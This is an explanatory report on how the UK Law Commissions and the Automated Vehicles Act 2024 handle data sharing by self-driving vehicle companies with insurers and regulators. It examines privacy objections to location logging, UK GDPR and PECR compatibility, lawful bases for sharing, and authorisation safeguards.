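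The inspectors will work separately from the in-use regulator, which will not be able to request or obtain their evidence and so cannot use it to impose a fine. This should make it easier for a company to speak openly about a mistake. However, an ASDE may face two investigations into the same crash. To limit the burden, the Department expects inspectors to avoid asking a company for data that they can get from another regulator.

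Automated passenger services can operate under separate permits, which may include conditions specific to the service. The Commissions recommended that permit holders publish an annual report on how they safeguarded passengers and met the needs of older and disabled people. The Department said that every permit would include a reporting condition and that an accessibility panel would help decide what holders should report.

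### The unfinished argument over insurers

In its 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport said the government accepted Recommendation 74 and "will consider mandating" disclosure to insurers where necessary, which does not commit it to doing so. Until ministers require disclosure under section 14, an ASDE that refuses an insurer's request does not breach an authorisation requirement under that section. If ministers do require it, the regulator could fine an ASDE that refuses or order it to comply.

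The Department expected that, without a legal duty, the companies holding the data would make agreements with insurers and their customers, perhaps partly through the terms of insurance policies. Relying on such agreements would leave the Commissions' competition concern unresolved, because an ASDE could offer good terms to its preferred insurer and poor terms, or none, to others.

The two industries have moved closer to agreement on basic disclosure. According to the Department, manufacturers generally support sharing data to establish liability, provided the amount is proportionate. The government was still discussing with both industries what data companies should record, and when, how quickly and in what format they should share it. Companies worried about revealing commercially sensitive information. If the government made sharing compulsory, the industry would also want guidance on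 getting consent from the user-in-charge or data owner.

Insurers also want data for purposes other than deciding liability when an automated vehicle is directly involved in a collision. For instance, they want to investigate whether an automated vehicle caused a crash between other vehicles, as in the earlier whiplash example. This is close to the purpose of Recommendation 74, because somebody may claim against the automated vehicle's insurer even though the vehicle hit nothing.

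Insurers also want to use the data to model risk and set premiums. This is harder to justify under the recommendation, because setting premiums is not part of deciding a claim and could require information about many drivers who have never had a crash. The Department asked for evidence on whether to require this wider sharing.

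## What privacy concerns were raised, and how were they answered?

Suppose a woman commutes in a car that can drive itself on ordinary roads. She switches the ADS on at the end of her street at 07:40 and off in the office car park at 08:25, then does the reverse each evening. Commuting 225 days a year, she creates 900 entries annually and about 2,900 over the 39 months for which the ASDE must keep them. Anyone who saw a week of entries could work out where she lives and works. Three years of entries might also show when she changed jobs, whether she regularly visits a clinic or a mosque, and when she is usually away from home.

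A self-driving vehicle's log can identify someone without containing their name. In their 2020 consultation paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission noted that a vehicle's registration number can be traced to its registered keeper through official records. A car that drives itself only on motorways would reveal less about the keeper's movements, because most of its log entries would be near junctions rather than at the keeper's home and office.

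UN Regulation 157 left location out of the data that vehicles must record because of privacy concerns, and it leaves data protection to each country. The Law Commissions therefore had to decide whether British law would allow a requirement to record location data. Their ability to do so was limited because most privacy questions were outside their terms of reference.

### The objections

Few respondents opposed recording location, but several supporters wanted safeguards. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission reported objections of several kinds.

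Oxbotica feared that the police might use a database for surveillance, searching it for every vehicle that had been in a certain place at a certain time. The Motorcycle Action Group warned that "if everything is monitored, nothing is private", and did not trust the state to hold so much information securely.

How much the police could find in a search would depend on what vehicles record. Under the Commissions' minimum list, a search for a particular junction would find only vehicles that had made a log entry there. Recording location for as long as the ADS was on, as Direct Line wanted, would help insurers most but would also be the most intrusive option, because the search would find every vehicle that had driven itself past the junction.

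The Faculty of Advocates, which represents advocates in Scotland, had "severe doubts" that keeping the data for years could be a proportionate interference with the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. It also worried about legal confidentiality, since the data could show that someone had visited a lawyer.

The needs of late claimants are relevant to proportionality, but the small size of the file is not, because the commuter's entries still describe three years of her life.

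Other respondents were concerned about security. The law firm Pinsent Masons saw a high risk of hacking and misuse of personal data, and the Bar Council wanted more research into how storing data for long periods would affect cybersecurity. Pinsent Masons also warned that American companies might not be able to transfer the data legally to servers in the United States.

The Law Commissions had themselves raised the risk that companies would use the data for other purposes, such as targeted advertising. They cited the Berlin Group, an international working group on data protection, which warned that companies might sell the data and that other people using the vehicle might access it.

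The law firm Shoosmiths pointed out that phones, satnavs and insurers' tracking devices already collect similar data, which weakens the claim that the log would be a new kind of intrusion. But people can usually choose whether to use those devices, whereas the log would be compulsory in every self-driving vehicle.

### Would data protection law allow it?

The Law Commissions concluded that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would allow vehicles to record location only with safeguards. The UK now has its own version, the UK GDPR. Location counts as personal data if it shows where a particular person was. A company needs a lawful basis for handling it and may keep only what is necessary for a specific purpose.

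The law gives extra protection to information about matters such as religion, health and sex life. A log could reveal all three by showing visits to a place of worship, a hospital or a lover. A company would then have to meet a second condition. The Commissions thought the condition for legal claims would cover both their main examples, the injured motorcyclist and the suspicious whiplash claim. Public bodies investigating crashes could rely on a separate condition for substantial public interest.

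Burges Salmon agreed that recording location was compatible with the UK GDPR. The Law Commissions noted that, by the time of their final report, the EU was drafting rules that would require automated vehicles to record GPS co-ordinates. This makes it hard to argue that European data protection principles rule out recording location altogether.

The Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003, which put an EU directive on electronic privacy into UK law, were more difficult. The Law Commissions thought the directive might well apply to a car connected to a mobile network, although its drafters had been thinking of telephones. Under these rules, a company can process location data only if the data is anonymous or the user has agreed to the processing as part of a service. The user can withdraw consent at any time.

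Countries could make exceptions for purposes such as investigating crime and protecting public security. The Commissions accepted that the crime exception covered only serious crime and could not be used to settle civil claims. They relied instead on the public security exception, which they thought would justify proportionate measures to prevent serious injuries to people such as cyclists and pedestrians.

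The Commissions also had to address a ruling by the EU's highest court against a Swedish order that made a telecoms company keep traffic and location data about all its users. They argued that their proposal was different because it would collect data to investigate the technology, rather than to look for unrelated crimes.

The law firm DAC Beachcroft replied that no court had tested or defined the public security exception, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission. KPMG considered the directive outdated. But the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said the rules were deliberately technology-neutral and protected people's devices as part of their private sphere.

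The Commissions' argument is reasonable for a seriously injured motorcyclist but much weaker for a whiplash claim, because an ordinary insurance dispute is hard to call a matter of public security. A few respondents suggested that the 2003 Regulations might need amending, but none of the Commissions' 75 recommendations proposed this. Parliament could amend the Regulations now that the UK has left the EU. The law firm Mills & Reeve warned that it should do so carefully, because the EU allows personal data to flow freely to the UK only while it considers British protection adequate.

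### Consent and anonymous data

Manufacturers wanted to require the owner's consent before data is shared with insurers. This would be a poor way to protect privacy, because the owner may not be the person the data is about. If an owner lends her car to her brother, her consent does not protect him. The ICO pointed out that automated vehicles often process data about several people, including passengers and pedestrians.

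The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, told the Law Commissions that data on human drivers should be collected for the in-use regulator's safety comparisons only if the drivers know about the monitoring and agree to it, for example by accepting an insurance policy that tracks their driving. It also wanted limits on how the information could be used against them.

Consent is more practical here, because the regulator can compare large groups without needing any particular person's record. But drivers who volunteer may be more careful than average, which would make human driving look safer than it is. The Commissions treated the Foundation's concern as a question of how to make the comparison, and did not decide whether to require consent.

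Others suggested making the data anonymous. According to the Law Commissions, Paul Erdunast said that data for a prosecution or an insurance claim has to identify someone, but he saw no reason why data for general safety monitoring should.

This distinction is sensible, but the data may be hard to anonymise. The ICO warned that data protection law still applies if someone could reasonably work out who the data is about. Removing the commuter's registration number would not be enough, because few people are likely to travel between her street and her office. For many safety comparisons, the regulator could avoid this problem by collecting overall figures, such as collisions per million miles, instead of records of individual journeys.

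### Why a legal duty makes sharing easier

One of the Commissions' reasons for a statutory duty to share data with insurers was that it would change the lawful basis for sharing. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission set out the argument as follows:

1. An ASDE can share personal data only if it has one of the lawful bases in Article 6(1) of the UK GDPR.
2. Without a new duty, it would probably rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), because the insurer needs the data to deal with a claim.
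3. It would then have to weigh the interests of the insurer and the victim against those of the person the data is about, such as the user-in-charge.
4. If legislation required it to share the data, it could rely on a "legal obligation" under Article 6(1)(c) and would not have to weigh these interests.

The duty would also make it harder for an ASDE to use a customer's privacy as an excuse for withholding evidence against itself. Parliament would decide in advance that fair claims justify some loss of privacy, instead of leaving each company to decide case by case. But the change would also affect the rights of the person whose data is recorded.

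| | Legitimate interests | Legal obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Must the sharing be necessary? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the company weigh the person's interests? | Yes | No |
| Can the person object under the UK GDPR? | Yes | No |
| Can the person have the data erased? | Sometimes | Not while the company needs it to comply |
| Must the company keep the data secure? | Yes | Yes |

Losing the right to erasure could matter when someone sells a car. The Law Commissions cited research suggesting that many owners may want their data deleted then. If the law requires the ASDE to keep the log for 39 months, the commuter could not make it delete her entries sooner.

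The requirement that sharing be "necessary" would therefore become the main protection. If an insurer handling a claim about one afternoon asks for the commuter's entire three-year log, the ASDE should refuse to send most of it, because the insurer only needs to know where her car was that day. If the entries reveal something sensitive, such as a hospital visit, the ASDE must also meet the extra condition for that kind of data.

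However, the ASDE would have a reason to send too much data. Withholding something the insurer needed could breach its authorisation, while the commuter might never learn that it had sent more than necessary. The regulator's code of practice could reduce this risk by limiting routine requests to data from a short period around the alleged collision, but the Commissions did not say what the code should contain.

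Since the Commissions reported, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has added a lawful basis for using personal data, called "recognised legitimate interests", which also does not require companies to weigh the person's interests. These recognised interests include detecting crime and responding to emergencies, so the new basis could help an ASDE answer a police request about the injured motorcyclist. They do not include settling insurance claims, so the Commissions' argument for a statutory duty to share data with insurers still applies.

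### Checking the company before authorisation

The Commissions' main safeguard was to make data protection part of authorisation. In 2020 they proposed that a company should explain to the regulator how it would record, store, access and protect data. The regulator would classify a vehicle as self-driving only if it was satisfied that the company had systems to comply with the GDPR. Of the 78 respondents who answered, 68 (87%) agreed, three disagreed and seven gave other answers.

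Burges Salmon worried that a company might use the regulator's approval as a defence if the ICO later investigated a data breach. It also pointed out that the regulator would need legal and technical experts. Five AI wanted the regulator to work closely with the ICO so that companies did not face conflicting demands.

The SMMT agreed that companies should explain their plans, but called it "slightly preposterous" to classify a vehicle as not self-driving because of the GDPR. Authorisation, however, would also test whether the company was fit to be responsible for the vehicle. A company that could not protect its users' data would be a poor choice, even though its privacy policy does not affect how well its vehicle drives.

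The final version, Recommendation 10(4), requires the authority to be satisfied, before it authorises a vehicle, that the vehicle has a suitable ASDE that has "demonstrated its ability to comply with relevant laws", including data protection law. The Law Commissions said the safeguards they had proposed in 2020 were now part of their recommendations on authorisation, but Recommendation 10(4) does not list the details a company must provide. Recommendation 12 requires an applicant to submit a safety case and an equality impact assessment, but does not mention a data protection plan.

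The check would happen before the company had collected much data from customers. The authority could suspend or withdraw authorisation if it later found that the company no longer met the conditions. This would be a severe penalty for a minor privacy breach, so the ICO would probably still do most of the enforcement.

The ICO had also asked how companies would tell passengers and pedestrians what data they collect, given that some automated vehicles have few or no screens. The developer Wayve said it could take only "reasonable steps" to erase images of people filmed in public. The Commissions did not settle either issue or the Faculty's concern about visits to lawyers, but they noted in 2020 that the government would have to consult the ICO when preparing legislation.

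### The 2024 Act and wider use by insurers

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with misuse of the data. Rules that require companies to share data must state the purpose, and section 42 makes unauthorised sharing an offence. An insurer that received the commuter's log to decide a claim could not sell it to an advertiser without authorisation.

The protection this gives will depend on the purposes ministers choose. Rules that allow sharing only to decide claims will be close to what the Commissions recommended. The wider uses that insurers want would raise further privacy concerns.

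One such use is investigating crashes in which an automated vehicle was only indirectly involved. Oxbotica told the Law Commissions that sharing location data could expose people who were merely nearby. The ASDE could limit this by checking whether a particular car was at the scene, instead of giving the insurer a list of every car in the area.

Sharing data for pricing would affect far more people, because an insurer might want regular information about every customer. DAC Beachcroft had told the Commissions that insurers would probably need data to set premiums and decide whether to renew a policy. Customers could agree to share it when they buy a policy, as some drivers already do, but they would have little real choice if every insurer required it. A legal duty to share the data would remove even that choice, and the ASDE would no longer have to consider whether the insurer's commercial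 interest outweighed the customer's privacy.
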